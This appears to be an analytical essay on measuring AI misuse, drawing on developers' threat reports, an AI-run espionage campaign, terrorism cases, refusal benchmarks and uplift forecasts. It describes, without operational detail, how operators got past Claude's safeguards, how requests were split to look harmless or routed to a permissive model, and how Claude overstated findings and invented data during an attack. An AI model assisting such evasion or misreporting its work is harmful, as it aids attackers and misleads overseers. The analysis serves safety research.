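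A developer can correct for this by having people check samples of both the flagged and unflagged conversations. The unflagged sample would have to be very large, because only about 1 in 10,000 unflagged conversations would be an attempt the classifier missed.

The count also depends on the unit. Anthropic describes a Chinese app studio that used Claude to run fake profiles on more than 20 dating apps, which advertised their service as fully human. In two weeks, the studio's 4,700 AI personas exchanged about 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. A developer could count this as one offender or as millions of harmful messages. A classifier that read one exchange at a time might have flagged none of them, because each one looked like ordinary role-play and showed no sign of the deception or the payments.

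OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) described a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or modifying code, that are innocent or abusive depending on their context. OpenAI said a meaningful share of threat activity fell into this zone.

A log usually ends with the model's answer. It gives good evidence about c (the share of attempts the model assists), but p1 (the chance of success with help) and s (the severity of one success) depend on what the user did next. Users occasionally return and reveal what happened, as when a weapons cell in Yemen asked Claude to help work out why a rocket test had failed. Agent logs are more informative because they can include the commands the agent ran on a victim's network and the data that came back.

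### Cases in developers' reports

Developers publish threat reports on the cases they consider most important. OpenAI said when announcing its October 2025 report that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes Anthropic's cases from August 2025, including a large extortion operation and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware.

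The table lists seven later cases. The first five come from Anthropic's September 2026 report and the sixth from OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026). The last is a Google case described in iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says*.

| What the user tried | What the model contributed | What the user achieved | Possible without the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
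| Build guided rockets (a cell in Yemen) | Guidance software and simulations | One test firing, which apparently failed | Probably, with a software engineer |
| Run about 70 fake news sites (a French advertising agency) | Articles in about 20 languages | At least 8,913 articles, with little real engagement | Yes, with more writers |
| Pass off AI personas as real people on dating apps (a Chinese studio) | Nearly all the personas' conversation | Contact with at least 25,000 people; losses not reported | Yes, with far more staff |
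| Break into European political organisations (one French-speaking hacktivist) | Help with finding flaws, writing tools and running attacks | Internal access to at least 14 of 42 targets | Doubtful for one person |
| Study how bird flu adapts to mammals (a researcher outside the US) | Mostly clerical help with planning and analysis | Early-stage plans | Probably |
| Plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister (a user linked to Chinese law enforcement) | Nothing; it refused | The campaign apparently went ahead | Yes |
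| Write custom malware (MUDDYCOAST, an Iranian group) | Help with code | New malware, but the group exposed its own servers to Google | Unclear; it had previously relied on public tools |

The last column is an inference from the published details. Anthropic's report defines uplift as how much more harm an actor caused with AI than they would have without it, and assesses it by an operation's speed, scale and depth. But none of these cases has a control group, so even Anthropic's investigators have to guess what the same people would have done without Claude.

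The Japanese case shows that a refusal may achieve little. ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign, but the user later asked it to edit status reports suggesting that Chinese law enforcement had launched the campaign anyway. The reports also described operators using AI models they ran themselves. OpenAI's evidence comes largely from the user's documents, which may be exaggerated, but its investigators found online activity consistent with some of the tactics described.

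Anthropic found a more direct example of users moving elsewhere. A platform serving virologists in countries where Claude isn't available automatically sent a competitor's more permissive model the requests that Claude would refuse. The platform's developer tested that those requests did not reach Claude. A low value of c for Claude therefore did little to reduce the help these users received overall.

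A model can also refuse most obvious requests and still give a lot of help. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator building spyware. Its safeguards were less consistent when the requests looked harmless by themselves, and it helped build a program that recorded keystrokes and took screenshots. A refusal test made up of openly malicious requests would have predicted the refusals well but missed the help Claude gave with requests that looked harmless.

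For propaganda, the records suggest that whether a model will write a message is a poor guide to the message's effect. Most of the content from the nine influence operations that Anthropic describes drew little or no authentic engagement. Content spread most widely where state media distributed it, as in the Central African Republic, where a Russian-run operation broadcast daily on an FM radio station. OpenAI found that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, and it attributed the difference mainly to the popularity of the accounts that posted them.

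Anthropic sometimes banned the accounts before an operation could find an audience, so low engagement doesn't always mean the content would have failed. Once an influence operation goes live, Anthropic also can't observe it directly and has to rely on public research and other companies' data.

Evidence of losses from fraud is weaker still. OpenAI banned a network, probably in Cambodia, that used ChatGPT and an automated chatbot to run a romance scam against Indonesian men. The scammers' own messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't verify this. A second group posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams. The FBI had issued a public warning about this scam, which confirms that it was real but doesn't show how much ChatGPT contributed. The scammers had mostly used ChatGPT for translation.

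It isn't clear that Anthropic's biological cases were misuse. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* says that researchers used the company's models to develop biological weapons. Anthropic's report says the work could support weapons development, but explicitly doesn't claim that the scientists intended harm. The bird flu research could also help health authorities recognise a dangerous strain early. Counting these cases as attempted attacks would therefore be misleading, although an accident or later misuse of the results could still do great harm.

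Google's threat intelligence group used a broader range of evidence for the May edition of the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), drawing on records from Gemini, its own research and investigations by Mandiant, which responds to break-ins at other organisations. Investigators who start with a break-in can see the damage and work backwards, but they may find no trace of any model the attacker used.

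The Google Threat Intelligence Group's differing assessments can all be true if attackers mostly use models to do familiar work faster. In November 2025, its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers were deploying new kinds of AI-enabled malware. The February 2026 edition described productivity gains in scouting targets, deceiving people and developing malware. Frontier Enterprise's *Chinese, Iranian hackers keep using AI to boost activities, says Google* reports that the group had not yet seen state-backed hackers or propagandists achieve breakthrough capabilities. By May, the group was describing "industrial-scale" use.

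Google has also identified what it believes is the first attacker to use a zero-day exploit developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its discovery may have prevented that. A record of harm would contain little or nothing about this case, even though the capability was real.

### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it to a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes is sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts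 as it found them and notifying the affected organisations.

The operators built a system around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and connected it mostly to freely available hacking tools. They chose the targets and evaded Claude's safeguards long enough to start the campaign. Claude then searched the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them and tested stolen passwords. In at least one case, Claude extracted data from a technology company and sorted it by intelligence value. People approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to attack and choosing which data to take.

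Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, based on the speed, number and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several operations per second. In its example of a break-in, Claude worked for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. The theft of a database took Claude 2 to 6 hours and a person 5 to 20 minutes.

This percentage measures how the work was divided, and uplift could be much smaller. An ordinary scanning program also does nearly all the work of checking thousands of computers, but a skilled team could replace it with another program. GTG-1002 was well funded and used tools that anyone could download, so it could probably have broken into some of the same organisations without Claude.

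Claude may have helped mainly by letting the group attack more targets at once. In a hypothetical case, a team working by hand attacks 5 organisations and gets into 2. With a model's help, the same team attacks 30 and gets into 5. Its success rate per target falls from 40% to about 17%, but the harm more than doubles, from 2 break-ins to 5. In an uplift trial that gave each participant only one target, the model would appear to make attackers worse.

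Claude also made mistakes that slowed the operation down, because the operators had to check everything it claimed. It often overstated its findings and sometimes invented data. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. Anthropic sees these mistakes as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Outsiders have good reason to be cautious about this account. Anthropic didn't name the victims, say exactly how many intrusions succeeded or publish technical indicators, such as internet addresses, that defenders could look for in their own records. It may have wanted to protect the victims or the investigation, but without these details outsiders can't check the link to China or the 80% to 90% figure. Anthropic did publish indicators for several of its September 2026 cases, which makes those easier to verify.

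Some of the report's conclusions also go beyond the evidence. Anthropic suggests that less experienced groups can now potentially carry out attacks like this, but a well-resourced state group ran this campaign, so it can't establish that. The 2026 case of the hacktivist who got into at least 14 organisations is better evidence. Anthropic also thinks the campaign probably reflects how attackers use other companies' models, though it acknowledges that it can only see how they use Claude.

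The case proves that a model could carry out most stages of a real intrusion against organisations that had not agreed to take part. Tests on the simulated networks the AI Security Institute used in 2026 couldn't prove this, because nobody defended those networks. But a handful of successes among about 30 targets gives only a rough estimate of Claude's success rate, and the targets weren't a random sample of organisations.

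### Trends among banned accounts

A larger set of cases might show whether misuse is becoming more dangerous. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched each account's activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods that Lukošiūtė and Swanda had used to write their test questions.

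Claude gave most of its help before a break-in. Two thirds of the accounts (560) used it to develop malware, but only 54 used it for lateral movement (going from one computer to others inside a victim's network). So a test that asks a model to write malicious code is closer to what these users wanted than a simulated attack on a whole network is. But the few users who sought help with lateral movement matter more if they do most of the harm, and their average risk score was higher (56.4 out of 100, compared with 46.8 for all the accounts).

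Guru and colleagues calculate each risk score by adding together the threat posed by the user, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Multiplying these parts, as in the formula for extra harm, could give a score of zero to an account with working malware but no known victim. Adding them still gives that account points, which is useful for deciding whom to investigate. The drawback is that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge.

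Between the first and second halves of the year, the share of accounts with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% to 56.1%. Guru and colleagues conclude that riskier use is growing, citing more activity of the kind that takes place inside a victim's network. They accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. For example, if Anthropic's investigators had become better at recognising network intrusions, they would have found more high-risk accounts even if attackers' behaviour had stayed the same.

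The selection of accounts makes the trend harder to interpret. The 832 are only some of the accounts that Anthropic investigated and banned, chosen because their records were detailed enough to classify. Users who do more with a model probably leave more detailed records, so minor offenders may be underrepresented. The analysis is fair evidence of what detected attackers ask for, but it doesn't give the total number of users or banned accounts, so it isn't evidence of how common those attackers are.

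A count of techniques can miss what makes an attacker dangerous. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the system that let Claude carry out one stage after another by itself. Benchmarks that test each technique separately would also miss this ability to link stages.

### Terrorism cases and causation

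Tech Against Terrorism, whose benchmark tests whether models will help terrorists, also tracks real cases. By July 2026, it had recorded more than 30 public ones in which AI served as an "operational assistant" in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. They involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths.

One of the deadliest was a car bomb near the Red Fort in New Delhi in November 2025, which killed at least a dozen people and injured more than 20. According to Tech Against Terrorism, quoted in The National, the "in-house engineer" of a group aligned with Al Qaeda had used ChatGPT and YouTube to research explosives and how to build a device. Tech Against Terrorism counted 11 AI tools across all its cases, but the article mistakenly links all 11 to this attack.

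If this account is correct, ChatGPT was one of the plotters' sources. To show that it caused deaths, investigators would need evidence that without it the attack would have failed, killed fewer people or never taken place. The engineer might have found the same information on YouTube alone. In Active Site's laboratory trial, novices rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model. But ChatGPT might have corrected a mistake that a video couldn't. It is unclear from the published account which instructions the plotters followed, what the engineer already knew or what ChatGPT answered.

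The uplift ratio U (p1 divided by p0) gives a way to think about the 70 deaths. If U were the same in every case, and the models didn't change how many people each attack killed, the number of deaths due to the models would be:

deaths due to models = 70 × (1 − 1/U)

If the models raised the plotters' chance of success from 45% to 50%, U would be 1.11 and about 7 of the deaths would be due to the models. If the models raised it from 10% to 50%, U would be 5 and 56 of the deaths would be due to them. If the models made no difference, none of the deaths would be due to them, even though every attacker had used one.

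We can't tell from the list of cases which of these is closest. As chatbots become more popular, more attackers will have used one, just as most have used a search engine or a phone. If 60% of people who plan attacks use chatbots for everyday tasks, many plots will involve a chatbot whether or not it makes them more likely to succeed. A better study would compare the success rates of plotters who used chatbots and similar plotters who didn't. Even then, more capable plotters might be more likely to use chatbots, which would make the chatbots look more helpful than they were.

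Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism argues in *Guardrails Under Test* that the search-engine objection is wrong about how a model helps, because it assumes one decisive piece of information. He thinks many small contributions can add up, particularly for someone who is radicalising alone. A model might settle a doubt, correct a misunderstanding or treat the person's plan as serious when nobody else would.

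This argument is reasonable, and it means a model could increase not only p1 but also N, by making more people willing to attack. Comparing a model's answer with a page of search results wouldn't detect the increase in N. But encouragement is also hard to identify from a case file, because a person who spends weeks discussing an attack with a chatbot may already have decided to carry it out.

Hadley cites sceptics who expect generative AI to make terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do. They point out that terrorists have historically preferred cheap, simple and accessible technology. Hadley accepts most of this, but thinks a free model without safeguards fits that description very well. His list of about 30 cases is compatible with both views, since neither depends on whether terrorists use AI.

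### Which cases go unrecorded

All these records leave out people who weren't caught. MUDDYCOAST came to light because it gave Gemini code containing its own servers' addresses and its encryption keys, which Google used to disrupt the group more widely. A more careful group might have got the same help unnoticed, so careless offenders are probably overrepresented in the known cases. Choosing which cases to publish can create the opposite bias. Anthropic says its September 2026 cases are the most notable and novel it has found and aren't typical, so treating them as typical would make the average offender seem more impressive than they are.

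Developers also decide which of their own failures to publish. A company may want to appear vigilant, but may not want customers or regulators to know how often its safeguards fail. A dramatic case can also advertise a model's abilities. Anthropic ends its report on GTG-1002 by arguing that the abilities that help attackers also make Claude crucial for defence. This is a reason to want confirmation from victims or independent investigators, though it doesn't make the report wrong. The public would know much less about misuse without threat reports.

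Models that people run on their own computers are a larger gap in these records. Hadley points out that a user can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and use it without an account or a provider's log. Some offenders already appear to run models themselves. A Chinese military researcher described in Anthropic's September report used a self-hosted model alongside Claude while building software to plan attacks on air defences. If Anthropic's safeguards improved and such users switched entirely to self-hosted models, Anthropic would record less misuse even if the same amount took place. Some commercial services also keep no record of conversations, and the virology platform used one to hide what its users were asking.

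Failed attempts often go unrecorded. A person who gets bad advice from a chatbot and gives up may never come to anyone's attention. Police and court records arrive months or years late and, as Hadley notes, include only the cases that lead to a charge. If a model gave useless instructions to 100 would-be bombers and useful ones to one, the public record might include only the person it helped, and the model would seem to reliably help people build bombs.

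Logs can preserve some failures that the news wouldn't report, including the failed rocket test and the passwords that Claude invented for GTG-1002. But developers interrupt the attempts they detect. If Anthropic bans an account halfway through an attack, nobody can observe whether the attack would have worked. Outcomes are therefore most likely to be missing for the cases that the developer monitored best.

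### Comparing safety scores with recorded misuse

These records don't show whether models with better safety scores are misused less. The conversation sets and threat reports described here count or describe misuse, but they don't compare it with pre-release test results across many models.

None of the misuse cases in Anthropic's September report involved the more heavily protected Claude Fable or Mythos models, apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Strong safeguards may be the reason, but offenders also had less opportunity to use these models, because Mythos isn't available to the general public and Fable was a recent release. The bird flu case is more direct evidence about the effect of safeguards, because Anthropic says its biological safeguards restricted the researcher to its weakest models. This may have reduced the help the researcher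 got, but one case can't show how well a safety score predicts such an effect.

Raw counts from different developers would be misleading for this comparison. If 1,000 people misuse one company's model and the company catches 10% of them, it reports 100 offenders. If 300 people misuse a rival's model and the rival catches half, it reports 150. The rival's model looks more dangerous, although more than three times as many people misuse the first company's. A fair comparison would also need the number of users, since a popular model will attract more offenders even if it is harder to misuse.

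Researchers would therefore need random samples of conversations from several developers, labelled by the same rules. The samples would have to be huge. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is misuse with one model and 1.2 in 10,000 with another. Even with perfect labels, researchers would need about 4.3 million conversations from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would need more if a few users were responsible for much of the misuse.

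Testing whether safety scores predict misuse rates would also require many models. If the two had a correlation of 0.6 across ten models, the 95% interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, which includes both no relationship and a very strong one. Ten models from only three companies would be even less informative.

Even perfect data of this kind would connect safety scores only to requests for help. Connecting them to harm would require matching the accounts to outcomes in records from banks, police forces and firms that investigate computer break-ins. Those organisations would need to record which AI models, if any, each offender had used, including models run on the offender's own computer. Privacy law and continuing investigations would make these records hard to share, but an independent body could link them and publish only the totals.

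In an easier test, a developer could strengthen its safeguards for a random half of its accounts and compare later misuse in the two groups. Both groups would have the same model and the same detection system, which would remove many of the problems with comparing companies. The developer would still have to find out where the refused users went, because some would open new accounts and others would send their requests to a different model, as the virology platform did.

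## Attempts to turn test scores into forecasts

Developers have no record of a model's misuse when they decide whether to release it, so they need a way to estimate harm from test scores. The simplest forecast is that a model will add almost no harm of a particular kind.

### Ruling harm out

If a model can't do one step of a harmful project even when testers switch off its safeguards, give it tools and let experts write the prompts, an ordinary user is unlikely to get useful help with that step. So the chance of success with the model (p1) stays close to the chance without it (p0).

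This argument covers only the step that the model failed. Suppose a project has two difficult steps, and a novice has a 10% chance of completing the first and an independent 5% chance of completing the second. The novice would complete both 0.5% of the time. A model that doesn't help with the second step but raises the chance of completing the first to 80% would increase the overall chance to 4%, eight times as high. To rule out uplift for the whole project, testers have to show that the model can't help with any of the difficult steps, or that novices practically never get past the step it can't do.

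The model's score also has to be very low, not just lower than an expert's. A model that answers 20% of the questions correctly does poorly compared with an expert biologist, but it might still help someone who would otherwise have answered 5% correctly.

A high score is much weaker evidence of danger than a low score is of safety. For example, 99% of dangerous models might pass a knowledge test, but 80% of harmless ones might pass too, because doing harm also takes equipment and practical skill. If a tester initially thinks a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless, failing the test lowers the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to about 5%, while passing raises it only to about 55%.

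Once a test is saturated, every new model passes it, so testers never see a failure, which would be the most informative result. A harder test fixes this only until models pass it too.

### How developers' frameworks use the argument

An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* relied on this reasoning. Anthropic could deploy a model with its standard safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from certain thresholds. Otherwise it had to add stronger safeguards first. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had also committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

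By February 2026, Anthropic's models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low (Anthropic 2026). The passes weren't strong evidence that the risk was high either, and Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but found the results ambiguous too, especially because more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

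Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, doesn't specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It recommends that developers make "a strong argument" that people won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model. For chemical and biological weapons, it expects this argument to depend largely on safeguards that are hard to get around. (The policy still describes a case based mainly on a model's limited abilities, but for sabotage by AI systems and not for misuse.)

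The case for ruling out harm therefore now depends on c, the share of attempts that the model assists, instead of p1. This makes it less secure, because c can rise as soon as someone publishes a new jailbreak. A model's abilities can also improve after release, as people build better tools around it, but probably less suddenly.

For novel weapons, the policy's example of a baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023. A fixed baseline stops a developer from treating each release as a small step. If five successive models each raised the chance of success by 30% over the one before, the chance with the fifth would be about 3.7 times the original.

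OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also links safeguards to capability levels, and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework was still the foundation of its approach. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about the 2025 version, explains that a High rating in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity requires security controls, as well as safeguards against misuse before external release. The post notes that the framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability tests. OpenAI linked safeguards to capability in this way with GPT-6 Astra, taking precautions because it couldn't rule out the Critical level.

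### Weighting refusal rates by prevalence

If a developer can't rule harm out, it might try to estimate how much to expect. Yu and colleagues, who reviewed 210 safety benchmarks, suggest multiplying a model's failure rate by *prevalence*, the share of real requests that fall into a category of harm:

estimated exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The refusal rates come from *AIR-Bench 2024*, a benchmark of 5,694 prompts based on government regulations and company policies. The prevalence figures come from an automated moderation tool's labels for the WildChat conversations. The table shows the calculation for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model used only as an illustration.

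| Category | Refusal rate | Prevalence | Exposures per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 84.8% | 0.79% | 120 |
| Sexual content | 80.6% | 5.93% | 1,150 |

For violence, the calculation is 0.152 × 0.0079, or about 1.2 × 10⁻³. For sexual content, it is 0.194 × 0.0593, or about 1.15 × 10⁻². The second estimate is almost ten times the first. Prevalence accounts for a factor of 7.5, and the difference in refusal rates for a factor of only 1.3.

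Yu and colleagues say that this weighting preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one category because the formula multiplies every model's failure rate by the same number. The ranking can change when a developer adds the categories together. Claude 3 Opus refused an average of 85.1% of requests across these four categories, and Llama 3 8B, a small open model, refused 82.9%. But Opus refused fewer of the sexual requests (68.8% against 80.2%), so its total exposure is higher, at 2.0% of all requests against 1.4%.

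The weighted ranking could easily be the worse of the two for predicting misuse, because sexual content makes up 90% of Haiku's total exposure and much of that content may be fiction that harms nobody. Help with planning a massacre would barely affect the total.

Even correct figures of this kind estimate only exposure, meaning how often users receive a certain type of answer. They don't estimate harm, because they leave out how much the answer helps (p1 − p0) and how severe a success would be (s). A violent story and a workable attack plan each count as one exposure.

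The exposure estimates are also uncertain. A moderation tool's "violence" label covers many requests that nobody would put in a benchmark of harmful prompts, and a model may treat the two kinds differently. The refusal rate in *AIR-Bench 2024* counts only answers with the top score, so the formula treats an evasive answer as a failure. The figure for hate leaves out harassment, which the moderation tool labelled separately at 0.70%. Including it could make the prevalence up to six times as high. Yu and colleagues don't claim precision, but their table does support their point that even rough prevalence data can change how people interpret a benchmark.

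Failure rates also depend on how the testers word the prompts. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026), a successor to the 2024 benchmark, compares 14 models on the old prompts and on rewritten ones, in English and with the same LLM judge. The average safety score fell by only 0.06, but Kimi K2's fell from 0.81 to 0.62. Its shortfall from a perfect score doubled, from 0.19 to 0.38. A developer that used this shortfall as the failure rate would also double its estimate of exposure, although neither the model nor its users had changed.

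In the same tests, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both scored a perfect 1.00 because moderation software blocked every prompt before it reached the model. The formula would predict no exposure from either. But the blocked prompts included requests for advice in regulated fields such as medicine and law, which chatbots routinely discuss. The wording of the prompts or the way they were sent probably triggered the blocks, so a malicious user who asked differently might well get an answer.

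### From exposure to a cost

Yu and colleagues also estimate what one kind of failure might cost a company. They imagine a platform whose 1,000 daily users send ten messages each, and calculate its yearly liability for copyright infringement:

| Factor | Estimate | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Messages per year | 3.65 million | 3.65 million messages |
| Share that are jailbreak attempts | 1% | 36,500 attempts |
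| Share of attempts that succeed | 0.6% | 219 infringements |
| Share that lead to a legal claim | 0.2% | 0.44 claims |
| Cost of a claim | $31,591 | About $14,000 |

Yu and colleagues round each factor to a power of ten and get $10,000. They take the success rate from HarmBench and the jailbreak rate from WildChat. They estimate the share that lead to a claim by dividing the 3,944 copyright lawsuits filed in US federal courts each year by an estimated 2 million takedown notices. They have no reliable figure for how many jailbreak attempts concern copyright, so they use the figure for all jailbreaks.

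Unlike the exposure formula, this calculation includes the chance that a failure leads to a loss and the size of the loss. It doesn't include p0, but that matters little for a company's legal costs, since the company may be liable even if the user could have found the text elsewhere.

The cost per claim is probably much too low. The $31,591 figure averages past awards on a logarithmic scale, which gives very large awards little influence. If awards follow a bell curve on that scale, the ordinary average would be about $400,000, and the expected liability would be about $180,000 a year instead of $14,000. For the worst kinds of misuse, a typical case could be an equally poor guide to the expected harm, because a few catastrophes might account for most of that harm.

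Errors also accumulate when a forecast multiplies several uncertain numbers. If each of the five factors could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction, and the errors were independent, the result could be wrong by a factor of about 12. The range around the $14,000 estimate would then run from about $1,200 to $160,000.

Another example from Yu and colleagues concerns teenagers' welfare instead of misuse, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on the number of users. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each gave substandard answers 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that the potential harm from GPT-5.6 Sol is about 14 times greater, mainly because they assume that ChatGPT has a 59% share of these users and Claude has 3%.

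### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

None of these calculations includes uplift. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting the uplift ratio U (performance with the model divided by performance without it) from a model's benchmark scores:

U = β1 × BM1 + β2 × BM2 + … + βn × BMn

Each BM is a score on a public benchmark, and each β is the change in U that goes with one extra point. Researchers would estimate the βs from models they had already tested in human trials, then put a new model's scores into the equation. They would run another trial only as a spot check or when the forecast crossed a threshold. Each kind of misuse would have its own benchmarks. For biology, these might include graduate-level exams and a test of how reliably a model follows instructions.

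In an invented example with one benchmark, models that scored between 40 and 90 have been through trials, and the results fit this line:

U = 1 + 0.02 × (score − 40)

A new model that scores 70 would have a predicted U of 1.6, and the developer would get this estimate in an afternoon instead of waiting months for a trial. (The equation from Vaccaro and colleagues has no constant term, perhaps as shorthand. Without one, a model that scored zero on every benchmark would have a predicted U of 0, as if everyone who used it failed, when a useless model should have a U of about 1.)

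The main obstacle is the shortage of trials. Vaccaro and colleagues list nine public evaluations, but only five of them provide values of U, nine in total. All nine values concern biology, so they can't support a forecast for fraud or hacking. They also cover only about six different models or sets of models. An equation with a constant and five benchmark scores could match the average result for each of six models perfectly, even if the scores were random numbers.

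Claude 3.7 Sonnet also appears three times, with values of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32, but an equation based on its benchmark scores must give the same prediction each time. So no such equation, however good its benchmarks, could explain more than about 71% of the variation in the nine values. An equation that included the type of task and the participants' experience might explain more, but would require even more trials.

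The larger trials don't help much here because Zhang and colleagues' biology trial and Active Site's laboratory trial both gave participants models from several companies at once, so nobody can match the results to one model's scores. If researchers ran two trials a year, as Righetti of METR suggests, and included three models in each, they would have 30 values of U after five years.

By then, the relationship might have changed. If people become better at using chatbots, the same benchmark score will correspond to a higher U. If the control group can use last year's chatbot, U will fall even though the new model is no worse. A developer that relied on the forecast to approve a release would have a reason to train its models for the chosen benchmarks, which could raise or lower the scores without changing how much the models help people.

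Saturated benchmarks also limit the forecast. In the invented example, a perfect score of 100 gives a U of 2.2, so the equation could not predict the U of 5 that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example of a worrying effect. Two models that scored 97 and 98 would have almost identical forecasts, even if one was far more useful to an attacker.

Using several benchmarks may not solve this, because capability benchmarks tend to rank models in similar orders. If two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.95, the uncertainty in each benchmark's β is about three times as large as if they were unrelated. The forecast could still work for new models that do about equally well on both benchmarks, but it would be unreliable for a model that did much better on one than the other.

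The proposal is most plausible for its original purpose, estimating the uplift from a model after a minor update. The updated model's scores would be close to those of a model that people had already used in a trial, so the equation wouldn't have to predict far beyond its data.

### Checking whether a proxy task is valid

Even a perfect forecast of U would usually apply to a proxy task, and researchers would still have to work out what it meant for the dangerous one. The scheme that Vaccaro and colleagues propose turns the two tasks' ratings on 18 characteristics into a similarity score S, and S into the chance that the proxy is valid:

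chance that the proxy is valid = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59 × S))

Since this is only an example, its problems are points to settle before anyone relies on the method.

The paper gives two different standards for calling a proxy valid. The appendix sets a minimum correlation of 0.25, but the main text requires results on the proxy to explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks (an R² above 0.25), which means a correlation above 0.5. Predicting uplift on the dangerous task from uplift on the proxy would make the typical error 13% smaller than always guessing the average if the correlation were 0.5, and only 3% smaller if it were 0.25. Neither improvement would help much in deciding whether to release a model.

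The higher standard would also require less data to check. Researchers would need about 30 pairs of results for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5, but more than 120 pairs for a correlation of 0.25.

With the illustrative parameters, the chance that a test is a valid proxy rises only from 68% when similarity (S) is 0 to 91% when S is 1. Even a crossword, if it had nothing in common with building a virus, would have a 68% chance of being a valid proxy for it. Real data would presumably give a much steeper curve.

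The similarity formula needs correcting too. It multiplies the two tasks' ratings on each characteristic, adds up the weighted results, and divides by the product of the two tasks' weighted totals. The weights appear once in the numerator and twice in the denominator, so doubling all of them halves the similarity. The paper's worked example reports a similarity of 0.78 but doesn't give the weights used. With equal weights that add up to 1, the example's ratings produce a similarity of 1.08 between the two tasks and 1.22 between the proxy and itself.

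*Cosine similarity*, a standard alternative, is always 1 between a task and itself. It is 0.90 between the two tasks in the example, designing a way to make a harmless protein and planning how to acquire dual-use biological materials. The similarity is 0.99 on the 14 characteristics that describe the skills, knowledge and resources involved, but 0.65 on the four that describe risk, such as how easily others could detect the work.

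The proxy therefore closely resembles the target but differs in some of the features that make it dangerous. The difference may not matter when a model explains a laboratory method, since the explanation is the same whether or not anyone is watching, but it could matter a great deal to a person who has to buy materials without arousing suspicion.

Estimating the real parameters would take a lot of data. To calculate the correlation for one pair of tasks, researchers would need to measure uplift on both with many models. Twenty pairs and ten models would require 400 measurements, and only nine are now public. Since nobody can ethically run the most dangerous tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest first testing whether a proxy predicts results on similar tasks, then extending the findings to more distant ones. This would work only if similarity means the same thing for tasks researchers can't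 test as for those they can.

A review on the site PREreview objects that the framework treats tasks as fairly separate units, even though a model might help someone break a harmful project into innocent-looking parts over several weeks. Vaccaro and colleagues partly anticipate this by recommending that trials let participants use the model repeatedly, and by suggesting that sets of proxy tasks be matched with sets of dangerous ones. But a trial as long as a real project would be slower and more expensive than most completed so far.

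### Comparing forecasts with results

A forecast of exposure would be fairly easy to test. WildChat contains GPT-3.5's answers as well as its users' requests, and Yu and colleagues' table includes several versions of GPT-3.5. For one of them, the formula predicts that 2.9% of requests will lead to sexual content. Researchers could count how often that version produced it in WildChat. This would test the benchmark's failure rate but not the prevalence figure, which comes from the same conversations.

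A forecast of uplift is harder to test, because the trial has to be large enough to show if the forecast is wrong. The median predictions that Parry and colleagues collected before Active Site's laboratory trial imply a U of 2.25. Far fewer people with models succeeded than the forecasters expected, but the trial's interval for U was wide enough to include both 2.25 and 0.5.

A regression should also have to beat a simpler forecast, such as assuming that a new model has the same U as the previous one. In Anthropic's virus reconstruction trial, that forecast would have been off by only 0.15 from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, which is less than the gap between the two planning trials of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A regression's advantage, if it has one, would be easier to detect over a larger change, such as the 0.5 rise in U from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 on the same virus task.
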